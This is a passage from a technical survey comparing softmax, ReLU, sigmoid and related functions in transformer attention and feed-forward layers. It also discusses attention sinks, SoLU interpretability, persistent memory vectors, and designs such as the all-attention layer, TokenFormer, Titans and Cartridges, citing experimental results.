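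All of these results come from machine translation, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Results from language modeling agree with them. In the 370-million-parameter comparison by Zhang and colleagues, softmax over learned slots did clearly worse than SwiGLU. In *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2023) tested product-key memories, which build each slot's score from two partial scores so that searching many slots takes little computation. The original design used softmax, in imitation of attention. On Wikipedia text, a 47-million-parameter model with softmax had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.96. Switching to ReLU lowered it to 12.77, while an ordinary feed-forward layer with as many parameters gave 11.81.

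The fixed total and the steepness of the exponential are more likely to explain softmax's worse results than competition between slots, which probably does little harm. Csordás and colleagues also tried a top-K rule, which keeps the K largest ReLU coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Slots then compete to be kept, but the remaining coefficients keep their full size. With 2,053 slots, perplexity fell from 11.81 to 11.74 at K = 128 and to 11.68 at K = 512. The gain at K = 512 may be little more than noise, since on average fewer than 200 slots were active in any layer of the trained ReLU model, and a limit of 512 would seldom remove anything. A limit of 64 must remove many active slots, yet it raised perplexity only to 11.86.

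Softmax also did worse in a mixture-of-experts model, which chooses between whole groups of slots. Csordás and colleagues argued that since slots in a normal feed-forward layer do not compete, experts need not either. Scoring each expert with its own sigmoid gave a perplexity of 11.59, while two softmax versions gave 11.89 and 12.05.

### ReLU in the attention layer

If ReLU works better with many slots, it might also help attention with long texts, where every token is a slot. But when Shen and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU in attention, training failed to converge. The n/2 formula for the output's variance explains why. If s_i is a standard normal variable, its square averages 1, and half of that comes from positive values, so each term ReLU(s_i)v_i has variance 1/2 and the sum of n terms has variance n/2. The same formula applies to a feed-forward layer, but there n is fixed, whereas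 in attention it varies from text to text and, in a causal model, from one position to the next.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives the example of writing a text twice in a row, which doubles the output of unscaled ReLU attention at the last position but leaves an average unchanged.

Shen and colleagues divided the ReLU weights by γ√(n/2), where γ is a constant they chose. The model then trained, but it reached only 33.19 BLEU, and 94% of its attention weights were zero. They then added two penalties to the training loss. One encourages the weights to sum to one, as softmax forces them to, and the other keeps them from spreading too evenly. With these penalties, the model reached 34.56 BLEU, slightly better than softmax. The advantage was bigger on longer documents. At 128 tokens, the ReLU model and the ordinary transformer were level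 (31.22 and 31.19), but at 1,024 tokens the ReLU model scored 32.89 and the transformer 31.74.

Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, found a simpler remedy: dividing the ReLU weights by n itself. In image classifiers of several sizes, this approached or matched softmax for the same amount of computation. They also tried other powers of n between 0 and 1, and those close to 1 generally worked best. Of the activation functions they tried, including GELU and the sigmoid, none stood out. They were unsure why dividing by n helps, but suggested that part of the reason is that softmax weights average exactly 1/n, so the division keeps the weights at a size that suits settings chosen for softmax.

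Dividing the ReLU output by √(n/2) keeps its variance constant as the text length n grows. Dividing by n instead gives a variance of 1/(2n), which shrinks at the same rate as softmax's variance of e/n.

Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues at Apple reached a similar conclusion with a sigmoid in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024). They passed each score separately through a sigmoid with a bias of −log n, where n is the length of the text. The weight of a token with score s is then eˢ/(eˢ + n), or about eˢ/n when n is large. They argue that scaling by length works because the output then approaches a finite limit as the text grows. With this bias, or another way of keeping the initial outputs small, sigmoid attention matched softmax in language, vision and speech models. In *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), it had a lower loss than softmax on all six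 held-out datasets of single-cell data.

Attention can therefore do without competition between tokens, provided that something else controls the scale of its output.

### Contributing nothing

A softmax head must place its weight somewhere even if no token is relevant. In many language models, heads put it on the first token of the text, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. Ran-Milo proved that this is unavoidable for some tasks. In his example, a head must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this almost without error must put nearly all of its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. ReLU attention solves the task exactly with no weight on the first token, and experiments with small trained models agreed with the theorems.

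In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) regard the softmax denominator mainly as an aid to stable training, because some variants of attention replace it with a simple rescaling of each head's output. Ran-Milo's result shows that the denominator also restricts what a head can compute.

The fourth slot of the example can serve as a sink if its value is (0, 0). The ReLU output stays at (2, 1), but the softmax output shrinks to about a third, from (0.73, 0.28) to (0.25, 0.09). Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator has the same effect without an extra slot. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying the ordinary softmax weights by a gate between 0 and 1, which approaches 0 when the scores are low compared with the constant. In the example, the constant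 is e³ and the gate is 0.34. A feed-forward layer needs neither the sink nor the constant, because each of its slots has its own threshold.

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, tried to combine the two behaviors. Their function keeps a denominator but lets attention weights be exactly zero:

softpick(s)_i = ReLU(e^(s_i) − 1) / Σ_j |e^(s_j) − 1|

The scores 2, 1 and −2 give the weights 0.71, 0.19 and 0, which add up to 0.90. If every score is negative, all the weights are zero. In a model with 340 million parameters, attention sinks disappeared, over 99% of the attention weights were exactly zero, and the training loss was within 0.004 of softmax's. At 1.8 billion parameters, the gap in loss grew to 0.12. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 43.5%, compared with 49.4% for softmax. Zuhri and colleagues suggest that the many negative scores in long texts increase the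 denominator and so reduce the weight on the relevant tokens.

Sood and colleagues found that a model that leaves negative scores out of the denominator learns nothing when trained from random initialization. In every layer, some positions begin with no positive scores, so they pass back no gradient. Other positions have a denominator so close to zero that gradients exceed 10¹².

### SoLU, a feed-forward layer with built-in competition

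In 2022, researchers at Anthropic put softmax into the feed-forward layer deliberately, to make its hidden units easier to understand. Many units in language models respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted to make that spreading expensive. GELU is close to z·σ(1.7z), and they replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over all the units:

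SoLU(z)_i = z_i · softmax(z)_i

If one of four units has a score of 4 and the others have 0, the 4 drops only to 3.8. If all four have a score of 1, each drops to 1/4. A feature carried by a single unit therefore passes through nearly unchanged, while one spread over many units comes out much weaker.

Unlike plain softmax, SoLU allows negative coefficients and lets the output grow with the input. In the worked example, the coefficients are 1.44, 0.27 and −0.03. Doubling x raises the first to 3.52. It lowers the second to 0.24, even though the second slot's score doubles, because slot 1 gets a larger share of the softmax weight.

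SoLU alone made the units look much easier to interpret, but it reduced performance as much as shrinking the model by 30–50%. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by applying an extra layer normalization to the coefficients before they multiply the values. With this change, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

Like the fix in the translation experiment, this one has the side effect of cancelling the softmax denominator. Elhage and colleagues point out that LN(SoLU(z)) equals LN(z·eᶻ). In the function that the model computes, the units still affect one another, but now because layer normalization divides all the coefficients by their common standard deviation.

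"Softmax Linear Units" compared the interpretability of 60 units from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes. Evaluators, who did not know which model a unit came from, spent a minute or two on the passages that activated it most strongly. They marked the unit as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable units from about 35% to about 60% in models of 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers. Layer normalization without SoLU gave about half the improvement in the one model where it was tested.

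The improvement in interpretability may be partly illusory. Features spread over many units come out of SoLU as small numbers, and layer normalization can scale them up again. Elhage and colleagues examined about a thousand activations of a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Unrelated words were much more common among the weak activations after layer normalization than before it. This check was informal and not blinded, but it supports their suspicion that other features were still passing through as small activations. They later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the interpretability test because it covers only strong activations.

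Zhong and colleagues propose that feed-forward layers use ReLU-like functions because a less selective function lets a layer store many unrelated facts in the same slots, whereas attention needs the exponential to single out one token. As evidence, they cite the SoLU models' worse performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. This is weak evidence, because the SoLU models also did better at arithmetic, and Elhage and colleagues saw no consistent trend across their tests.

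Work on built-in competition continues on a small scale. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes small networks in which each hidden unit inhibits the others in proportion to its activity. For language models, the original motive has weakened, because ordinary hidden units have turned out to be more readable than SoLU's designers found them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested the units of eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on 113 classification tasks, using a single unit as the detector for each task. It compared them with the features of transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using features that are rarely active. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ordinary units averaged between 0.81 and 0.86, and they beat the transcoder features in all eight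 models. To make activity sparse, the study kept only the 32, 64 or 128 largest coefficients of a trained model, which adds competition between the slots without retraining them.

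## Can persistent vectors replace the feed-forward layer?

Vaswani and colleagues tried this substitution in the same 2017 appendix where they pointed out the resemblance between feed-forward layers and attention. In each block of an English–German translation model, they replaced the feed-forward layer with a second attention layer whose keys and values were learned parameters. This layer used softmax and had its own heads, query matrix and output matrix. They left the attention between words unchanged.

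The two persistent-vector versions each have 2,097,152 parameters per layer, the same as the feed-forward layer. Every key and value has 64 entries. The scores are for the development data.

| Layer after self-attention | Perplexity | BLEU | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, 2,048 slots | 4.92 | 25.8 | 12 hours |
| Attention, 1,536 learned pairs per head | 4.92 | 25.5 | 16 hours |
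| Attention, 512 learned pairs per head | 4.86 | 25.9 | 16 hours |

The first version has 8 heads. For the second, the appendix text gives 8 heads but the table gives 16. If the parameter count is correct, the second version must have 16 heads. With 16 heads, the key-value pairs take 16 × 512 × 128 parameters and the query and output matrices take 2 × 512 × 1,024, for a total of 2,097,152. Eight heads would need half as many.

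Both versions come within 0.3 BLEU of the original model, and Vaswani and colleagues call the results "similar". But each training step of the first version took about 30% longer, although in theory it needs the same amount of computation.

This result is hard to reconcile with the experiment of Shen and colleagues, whose translation model lost more than a BLEU point when softmax replaced ReLU. Two features of the 2017 layer may explain the difference. It multiplies the learned keys and values by √512, or about 23, to bring them closer in size to activations, which counteracts the tiny outputs that Shen and colleagues observed. It also has a separate softmax in each head, so 8 or 16 slots can receive a large weight at the same time. Vaswani and colleagues did not test either feature on its own.

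### The all-attention layer

In 2019 Sukhbaatar and colleagues went a step further and did without a second layer. In their all-attention layer, each head computes keys and values from the tokens as usual and then adds N learned pairs (k′_i, v′_i) to the list. These are the persistent vectors. With q for the query at position t, the scores are

z_s = q·(k_s + u_{t−s})/√d_h for the token at position s,

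z′_i = q·k′_i/√d_h for persistent vector i.

The vector u_{t−s} marks how far back the token is. Persistent vectors have no position, so they get no such term. One softmax covers both kinds of score, and the head outputs

y_t = [Σ_s exp(z_s)(v_s + u_{t−s}) + Σ_i exp(z′_i) v′_i] / [Σ_s exp(z_s) + Σ_i exp(z′_i)]

From here on, everything works as in ordinary attention. One all-attention layer takes the place of a whole transformer block.

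Each head has its own persistent vectors. With H heads of dimension d_h = d/H, a layer has H × N × 2d_h = 2Nd persistent-vector parameters, while a feed-forward layer with m slots has 2md parameters. The two counts are equal when N = m, whatever the number of heads. The large models, with d = 512, eight heads and N = 2,048, have more but shorter slots than a feed-forward layer of the same size: 16,384 slots of length 64 per layer, compared with 2,048 of length 512. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compare this arrangement to several small feed-forward layers working in parallel.

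Huben and Morris link persistent vectors to their own exact conversion of SiLU units into attention heads. The conversion requires a constant token, which could be a single persistent vector shared by all heads, but it also needs thousands of heads. The all-attention layer instead has eight heads and thousands of persistent vectors, and there is no guarantee that it can reproduce a given feed-forward layer.

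### Stored and contextual information compete

To see what the joint softmax does, write C = Σ_s exp(z_s) for the tokens' part of the denominator and P = Σ_i exp(z′_i) for the persistent vectors' part, and let

λ = P/(C + P)

be the share of the softmax weight that goes to the persistent vectors. Dividing the tokens' sum by C + P is the same as dividing it by C, which gives ordinary attention over the tokens, and then multiplying by C/(C + P) = 1 − λ. The same works for the other sum, so

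y_t = (1 − λ) · (attention over the context) + λ · (attention over the persistent vectors)

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derives this identity for prefix tuning, which adapts a pretrained model by training only a few extra key-value pairs in its attention layers. The paper also notes that the second term has the form of a two-layer network with softmax as its activation function. Each head of an all-attention layer therefore contains a small softmax feed-forward layer and multiplies that layer's output by λ.

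A standard block has no such factor. The feed-forward layer adds its full output after attention, however much weight a head gives to a name in the text. In the all-attention layer, a head that gives 90% of its weight to tokens has only 10% left for its persistent vectors.

The factor λ also depends on tokens that don't affect how well the query matches the persistent vectors. Suppose a head sees two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 and has two persistent vectors that both score 1. Then C = 8.39, P = 5.44 and λ = 0.39. With 100 more tokens that score 0, C rises to 108.39 and λ falls to 0.05, although the query and the persistent vectors are the same. If all scores were equal, 2,048 persistent vectors would get 99.95% of the weight at the first token of a text and 20% once the head could see 8,192 tokens. Training can offset this by giving the persistent vectors higher scores, but a feed-forward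 layer does not have this problem.

The order of operations also changes. A feed-forward layer receives x + Attention(x), so it can use information that attention has just brought in from the context. If a head has just copied "Blade Runner" to the current position, a slot in the same block can respond to it. In an all-attention model, the query for the persistent vectors comes from x itself. The name of the film joins the residual stream at the end of the layer, so persistent vectors can't respond to it until the next layer. He and colleagues call the first arrangement "sequential" and the second "parallel". Depth makes up for much of this difference, since in a stack of 36 layers all but the first can use information that earlier layers have added.

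### Results and confounds

Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained language models on three sets of Wikipedia text. The table gives bits per character for enwik8 and text8, which the models predict one character at a time, and perplexity for WikiText-103, which they predict word by word. Lower is better for both measures, and parameter counts are in brackets.

| Data | All-attention model | Transformer |
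|---|---|---|
| enwik8, small models | 1.01 (39M) | 1.02 (39M) |
| enwik8, large models | 0.98 (114M) | 0.98 (209M) |
| text8, small models | 1.11 (38M) | 1.11 (38M) |
| text8, large models | 1.08 (114M) | 1.07 (209M) |
| WikiText-103 | 20.6 (133M) | 24.0 (151M) |

The all-attention models match the transformers on characters, in two cases with little more than half the parameters, and clearly beat one on words. The comparison on words is the least informative. All the all-attention models and the transformers in the first four rows have an adaptive attention span, where each head learns how far back to look. The WikiText-103 transformer, a Transformer-XL, does not have one, so its deficit of 3.4 points could come from the missing adaptive span as well as from its feed-forward layers. A bigger Transformer-XL with 257 million parameters reached 18.3.

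Depth is also a confound. The small all-attention models have 18 layers, each with N = 1,024. A standard transformer of the same width, with the usual 2,048 slots per block, reaches the same size with 12 blocks. The all-attention model therefore attends over the context 18 times instead of 12, and the extra rounds could explain some of the performance credited to the persistent vectors.

The data sets are also small, at around 100 million characters or words each. The 209-million-parameter transformer has about two parameters for every character it trained on. With so little data, extra parameters may help very little, which makes it easier for a smaller model to match a larger one. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also randomly dropped 30% to 40% of the attention weights during training, and such heavy regularization is another sign that extra parameters may help little here.

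### Taking the layer apart

More can be learned from the variants of the large text8 model that Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained. They summarize the outcome as a ranking.

| Variant | What changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No persistent vectors | N = 0 | Poor |
| Attn-split | One softmax for tokens, another for persistent vectors | Worse than all-attention |
| Single-head | As attn-split, but with one set of full-length persistent vectors per layer | Worse than attn-split |
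| Head-split | Half the heads see only tokens, the other half only persistent vectors | Does not work well |
| FF-attn | An ordinary transformer with softmax in place of ReLU | Worse than all-attention |

Removing the persistent vectors cuts the model from 114 million parameters to 38 million. The poor result therefore confirms that the layer needs the extra capacity, but using those 76 million parameters in any other way might also have helped. Performance was already good with 1,024 persistent vectors per head, half the usual number.

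Attn-split removes λ. As in a standard block, stored and contextual information then no longer compete, but the model gets worse. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that computing the two kinds of attention jointly is beneficial, but they do not explain why. λ may help by letting a head rely on the text when a token matches strongly and fall back on stored vectors when none does.

The single-head variant's slots are more like those of a feed-forward layer, because each key is again compared with the input in all 512 dimensions. It did worse than attn-split, which divides the same number of parameters among eight times as many shorter slots. Head-split separates memory from context even more strictly, but the test is unfair because half of its persistent vectors go unused, leaving it with fewer parameters than the others, and only half of its heads can attend to the text.

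FF-attn, the most literal version of the correspondence, keeps the feed-forward layer after self-attention and changes only its activation function, from ReLU to softmax. Because this design has two layers per block, Sukhbaatar and colleagues cut the number of blocks from 36 to 24 and widened the feed-forward layers to 3,072 slots. They conclude from its lower performance that the change to softmax alone does not explain the success of the all-attention layer. This result is not enough to tell which of the other differences matters, because FF-attn also has a third fewer self-attention layers.

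The two variants that most resemble a feed-forward layer, single-head and FF-attn, both did worse than the full design, which makes it harder to read the experiment as support for the correspondence. The best design used many short slots that competed directly with the tokens, and an ordinary feed-forward layer has neither feature.

### Replacing feed-forward layers with more attention

Geva and colleagues objected that a working replacement reveals little about ordinary feed-forward layers. Their objection has since become stronger, because one can remove the feed-forward layers without putting persistent vectors in their place.

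*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* compares a model with 20 attention layers, no feed-forward layers and 24 million parameters to three standard transformers, each matched to it in a different respect. All four models trained on 105 billion tokens, mostly synthetic text that spells out reasoning. The gaps in prediction error between the models are given in nats (natural-logarithm units), and a gap of 0.1 nats means about 10% higher perplexity.

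| Standard transformer with the same… | Blocks | Parameters | Lead over the attention-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87M | 0.470 |
| Training computation | 9 | 43M | 0.263 |
| Parameters | 4 | 24M | 0.006 |

The first row resembles the 2019 test with N = 0, and the result is similarly bad. But using the saved parameters for more attention layers almost closes the gap. The remaining gap is small but apparently real, since two pairs of training runs gave 0.0055 and 0.0054. In a third pair, the sign reversed after the standard model became unstable late in training.

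Persistent vectors can therefore replace feed-forward layers. In small models, extra attention layers with no fixed slots can replace them too. If both work, the success of either is weak evidence about what the original layers were doing.

After training on 31 billion tokens, the attention-only model trailed by 0.011 nats over a sample of the training text as a whole, but by 0.052 on the questions that open each document, where there is little earlier text to draw on. The researchers had wrongly expected the largest gap on answers to memorization exercises. They now attribute the larger gap on opening questions to weaker recall of knowledge stored in the weights. Before training a new pair of models, they used this explanation to predict a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats on educational web pages, and they measured 0.040.

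The benchmarks fit this account only in part. The attention-only model did better on SciQ, science questions that come with a passage containing the answer (74.2% against 66.1%), and worse on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage (11.1% against 13.4%). But in the pair trained on web pages, the attention-only model did better on LAMBADA (20.3% against 18.1%). The researchers suggest that a model can infer the last word from the passage when the kind of text is familiar, but has to rely on recall when it is unfamiliar. That may be right, but then LAMBADA can count as a test of recall for one model and not for another.

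Two short proofs in the study help explain what persistent vectors add to plain attention. One shows that a head without them can only output an average of vectors computed from the tokens it sees, so it can select and move what the text contains but cannot add to it. Persistent vectors give each head N more vectors to include in the average, whatever the text.

The other proof concerns a text of a single token. The softmax then covers only one item, so its weight is always 1, and the whole network reduces to a product of fixed matrices, apart from one number per layer from normalization. With persistent vectors, the head attends over N + 1 items even at the first token, and the weights change with the query. Persistent vectors thus restore the nonlinear transformation of each token, independent of other tokens, that feed-forward layers normally provide.

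### Speech recognition and TokenFormer

Researchers applied persistent vectors to speech recognition within months. In *DFSMN-SAN with Persistent Memory Model for Automatic Speech Recognition*, You, Su and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 10,000 hours of Mandarin. It had 30 layers that combine neighboring moments of sound and three self-attention layers with persistent vectors added. With 64 vectors, the character error rate fell from 4.95% to 4.48% on a public benchmark and from 28.7% to 25.4% on spontaneous speech. Error rates were about the same with 128 or 256 vectors.

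Because the rest of the model stayed in place, this experiment tested adding persistent vectors, not replacing feed-forward layers with them. The number of vectors made little difference. If they stored general knowledge about speech, one would expect 256 of them to hold more than 64. The benefit may come from something a few vectors can already supply, such as a place for a head to put its attention weight when no sound is relevant. You and colleagues left the question of what the vectors had learned to future work.

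*TokenFormer* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from the feed-forward layer to every matrix in the transformer block. To get a query, TokenFormer compares x with a list of learned keys and adds up the matching values, instead of multiplying x by W_Q. It computes keys, values and the attention output in the same way, each with its own list, and uses one more list in place of the feed-forward layer. The attention between tokens still uses softmax.

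For the learned lists, softmax gave very small gradients and unstable training, so Wang and colleagues replaced it. Given n scores A_1, …, A_n, the coefficient of slot i is

GELU(√n · A_i/‖A‖)

where ‖A‖ is the length of the list of scores. The factor √n/‖A‖ divides the scores by their root mean square. In other words, the layer applies RMSNorm (without a gain) across the slots and then an ordinary GELU. For the scores 2, 1 and −2 of the earlier worked example, the coefficients are 1.01, 0.41 and −0.14. They do not add up to one, and one is negative. Doubling the scores leaves them unchanged.

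Wang and colleagues tested the change in two steps on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark. With softmax, TokenFormer reached 79.6% accuracy. Replacing the exponential with GELU raised this to 81.7%, and normalizing by length instead of by sum raised it to 82.5%. This TokenFormer had 109 million parameters. A standard vision transformer with 86 million scored 82.3%, and a TokenFormer of that size scored 82.1%.

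TokenFormer replaces the feed-forward layer with a list of keys, a GELU and a list of values. This is a feed-forward layer without biases, plus one extra normalization. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues explain that they took the two-layer network, rewrote it as attention and used the result as their basic unit. The larger novelty is in the attention layer, where TokenFormer replaces four linear maps with small nonlinear networks.

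They did this mainly so that the model could grow. The model's width fixes the size of a matrix such as W_Q, but a list of slots can get longer without any change to the rest of the network. If a new slot starts with a key of zeros, its score is 0, and because GELU(0) = 0, the model's output doesn't change, provided the scale factor stays fixed. With softmax the output would change, because a score of 0 still adds e⁰ = 1 to the denominator and reduces the other slots' weights. An ordinary feed-forward layer with GELU or ReLU can grow in the same way, so the advantage comes from having slots and isn't specific to attention.

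Wang and colleagues started with a model of 124 million parameters and enlarged it in three steps to 1.4 billion, training on another 30 billion tokens at each step. In these runs the new keys started at random values, not at zero. The final perplexity was 11.77. A transformer of that size trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens reached 11.63 but used about three times as much compute in total. One trained from scratch on 30 billion tokens reached only 13.34. By the end, each feed-forward list had 34,480 slots for a residual stream of 768 numbers.

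TokenFormers trained from scratch also did well on language benchmarks. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 59.3%, compared with 55.2% for Pythia-1.3B, an open transformer trained on the same data. This comparison is less tightly controlled than the one on images, because the TokenFormer is somewhat larger and another group trained Pythia.

A later robotics model, *T2S* (2025), uses TokenFormer's layers to learn new skills one after another. *T2S* also identifies a weakness: the number of slots grows with every skill, and adding slots does not by itself keep the model from losing earlier skills.

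### Why feed-forward layers have stayed

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest modern repeat of the 2017 experiment, and softmax attention over learned keys and values did worse than SwiGLU layers by 0.30 nats. The 2017 baseline was weaker because its feed-forward layer used ReLU, but this can explain only a little of the gap, since Shazeer measured a difference of about 0.04 between ReLU and SwiGLU. The change from translation to general text, and from a small data set to a large one, may matter more, but no experiment has separated these factors.

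Zhang and colleagues improved on the ordinary feed-forward layer by borrowing attention's heads but not its softmax. Their design splits the input among several heads and gives each head a group of small SwiGLU networks. It had a lower loss than ordinary SwiGLU layers in models from 128 million to 1.3 billion parameters. A simpler version with one wide network per head stopped being competitive above about 128 million parameters, which they attribute to the ratio between the number of slots and the number of entries in each slot. This ratio is about 2.7 in an ordinary SwiGLU layer, but in the simpler version it rose from 16 in the smallest model to 45 in the largest. It is 32 in the large all-attention models of 2019, which have 2,048 persistent vectors of length 64 per head. That is some reason to expect the same problem with persistent vectors at larger scale, though the question has not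 been settled.

Leading open models, including the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, still have feed-forward layers. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* calls the feed-forward network a "fixed component" of the transformer since 2017. The documented reasons come from measurements in research papers, not from developers explaining their choices, and most concern speed or the amount of computation. The learned-attention layers of 2017 were slower for the same amount of arithmetic. At a text length of 2,048 tokens, the attention-only model in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* needs about twice as much computation per token as the standard model with the same number of parameters, because every additional attention layer compares each token with all earlier ones. The researchers recommend it mainly where memory is scarcer than computing power, as on a phone.

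TokenFormer has a different efficiency problem, since every token has to be compared with every slot in every list. Wang and colleagues propose treating each slot as a tiny expert and computing only a few of them per token, though they have not solved how to make communication between so many experts efficient. With element-wise activations, a model can skip a slot whose coefficient would be zero without changing its output. In an all-attention layer, however, each persistent vector contributes to the denominator of every attention weight, so leaving one out changes the weight of every token and every other persistent vector.

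## What do fixed slots learn when they are built in explicitly?

The all-attention model had no feed-forward layers, so its persistent vectors had to serve the same function. Many later designs keep most or all of the feed-forward layers and add learned slots alongside them, so the slots can specialize. When a head has only one or a few such slots, they mostly absorb unneeded attention. Learned slots have stored facts both in lists of up to several thousand slots trained on a single document and in memories of a million or more slots, of which each token reads about a hundred.

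### Attention sinks

In many models, heads use the first token of a text as an attention sink, where they put weight that softmax forces them to place somewhere. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows how much models depend on this sink. A model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. To save memory, Xiao and colleagues had Meta's Llama-2-13B keep only the latest 1,024 tokens in this cache while it processed a book of 65,000 tokens, and its perplexity rose to 5,158. When the model kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

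The content of the first four tokens hardly mattered, since perplexity was 5.60 with line breaks in their place. Xiao and colleagues explain that the earliest tokens make convenient sinks because every later position can attend to them. Dropping a sink from the cache removes a large term from the softmax denominator. If the sink had 90% of the weight, dropping it makes every other token's weight ten times as large.

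They then trained three 160-million-parameter models to test whether a built-in slot could take over the role. The first was an ordinary transformer. The second added 1 to the softmax denominator, which is the same as giving each head a slot whose key and value are zero. The third had one extra learned token at the start of every training text. The table gives perplexity on one book.

| Tokens in the cache | Ordinary | Zero slot | Learned token |
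|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 and latest 1,023 | 18.49 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 18.05 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The third model needed only its learned token to keep perplexity low, while the other two needed several tokens from the start of the text. Without the learned token, the third model's perplexity was 1,235. The causal mask prevents this token from attending to anything after it, so its key and value in each head are the same for every text, apart from any adjustment for position. The token therefore gives each head one persistent vector.

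### Learned attention biases

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a sink contributes roughly a constant to the output. In Llama-2-7B, four numbers in the residual stream are far larger than the rest, with sizes from about 480 to 2,600 in one example, where the median is 0.2. They occur only in entries 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break, whatever the text is about. The model needs these large values, but they carry almost no information about the text. Setting all four to zero in one early layer cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their averages over 100 texts left it at 68.94%.

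Heads attend strongly to the tokens with these values. Sun and colleagues split the output of an attention layer into the part from those tokens and the part from all the others. The first part was nearly identical at every position, so it acts as a bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output.

If models need such a bias, one can supply it directly. Sun and colleagues gave each head of GPT-2 one learned key k′ and one learned value v′. This is an all-attention layer with a single persistent vector, except that the model keeps its feed-forward layers. The model performed as well as both an ordinary GPT-2 and one with a learned sink token, but the massive activations disappeared only in the model with k′ and v′. The experiment used a small GPT-2, so it doesn't show what happens in large models.

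A single slot could hardly store facts. The head adds λv′ to its output, where λ is the share of the attention weight that the slot receives. The query can change λ but not the direction of v′, so the head can't use the slot to retrieve the director of *Blade Runner* for one query and the capital of France for another. The model also has only one such slot per head.

Slots that can hold information about each input don't always do so. Some vision transformers have "register" tokens, extra learned tokens that other researchers had thought might collect information about the image as a whole. Sun and colleagues took models with four registers and replaced the registers' vectors at every layer with averages over 10,000 images. This changed accuracy on ImageNet by at most 0.2 percentage points in models of four sizes, so the registers worked as constants for this task.

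### Persistent memory in Titans

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) gives a few fixed vectors a more ambitious role. Titans is a family of models from Google that combine attention over a limited window with a "long-term memory", a small network whose weights keep changing as it processes a text. The third part is a "persistent memory" of learned vectors p₁, …, p_N that the model places before the text and that stay fixed after training.

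Behrouz and colleagues give three reasons for including them:

- The long-term memory depends entirely on the current text, so the model needs something else to store knowledge of how to do the task.
- Feed-forward layers resemble attention with weights that don't depend on the data, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues showed with their softmax version, and the vectors should have the same function.
- Causal attention favors the first tokens of a sequence, which can hurt performance, and learned vectors at the start can spread the weight more usefully.

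A sink that stores nothing would satisfy the last reason, but the first two require the vectors to hold knowledge. The comparison with feed-forward layers is also loose. Each p_i passes through the attention layer's key and value matrices, so one vector determines both its key and its value, and it competes with the text for attention. A feed-forward layer has thousands of slots with separate keys and values, and these slots don't compete with the text.

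*Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, calls the vectors "task-specific embeddings". That description fits the design, in which the changing weights store what a particular text contains, leaving the fixed vectors to hold whatever is useful for all texts.

### Prefixes that carry a document

Fixed vectors inside attention can store a lot of information when trained to do so. A model that answers questions about a long document normally keeps the keys and values of all the document's tokens, which takes 84 GB for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 128,000 tokens. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replaced these keys and values with a shorter list of 128 to 8,192 learned key-value pairs per layer. They froze the model and trained only this list, which they call a cartridge. At run time, the user's question follows the cartridge as it would follow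 the document.

The first attempt trained the cartridge to predict each next token of the document. The cartridge memorized the text almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model did badly on any question that required more than reciting the text.

The method that worked has two steps, and both matter. First, the model gets a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens and produces a conversation with itself about it. Second, the cartridge trains on these conversations, without the passage, to make the model with the cartridge give each possible next token the same probability as the model with the passage in its context. On a translation task, training to match these probabilities scored 33.5 on chrF, a measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 24.9 for ordinary next-token prediction on the same conversations.

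Averaged across the benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of having the document in context while using 38.6 times less memory. They used up to 10 times less on questions about medical records and up to 100 times less on questions about research papers. In the translation task, the model uses a 484,000-token textbook to translate sentences into English from Kalamang, a language with few written resources. The book is too long for Llama-8B, whose context holds 128,000 tokens. A cartridge made from the whole book beat the model with the first 130,000 tokens in context by 11.0 chrF points.

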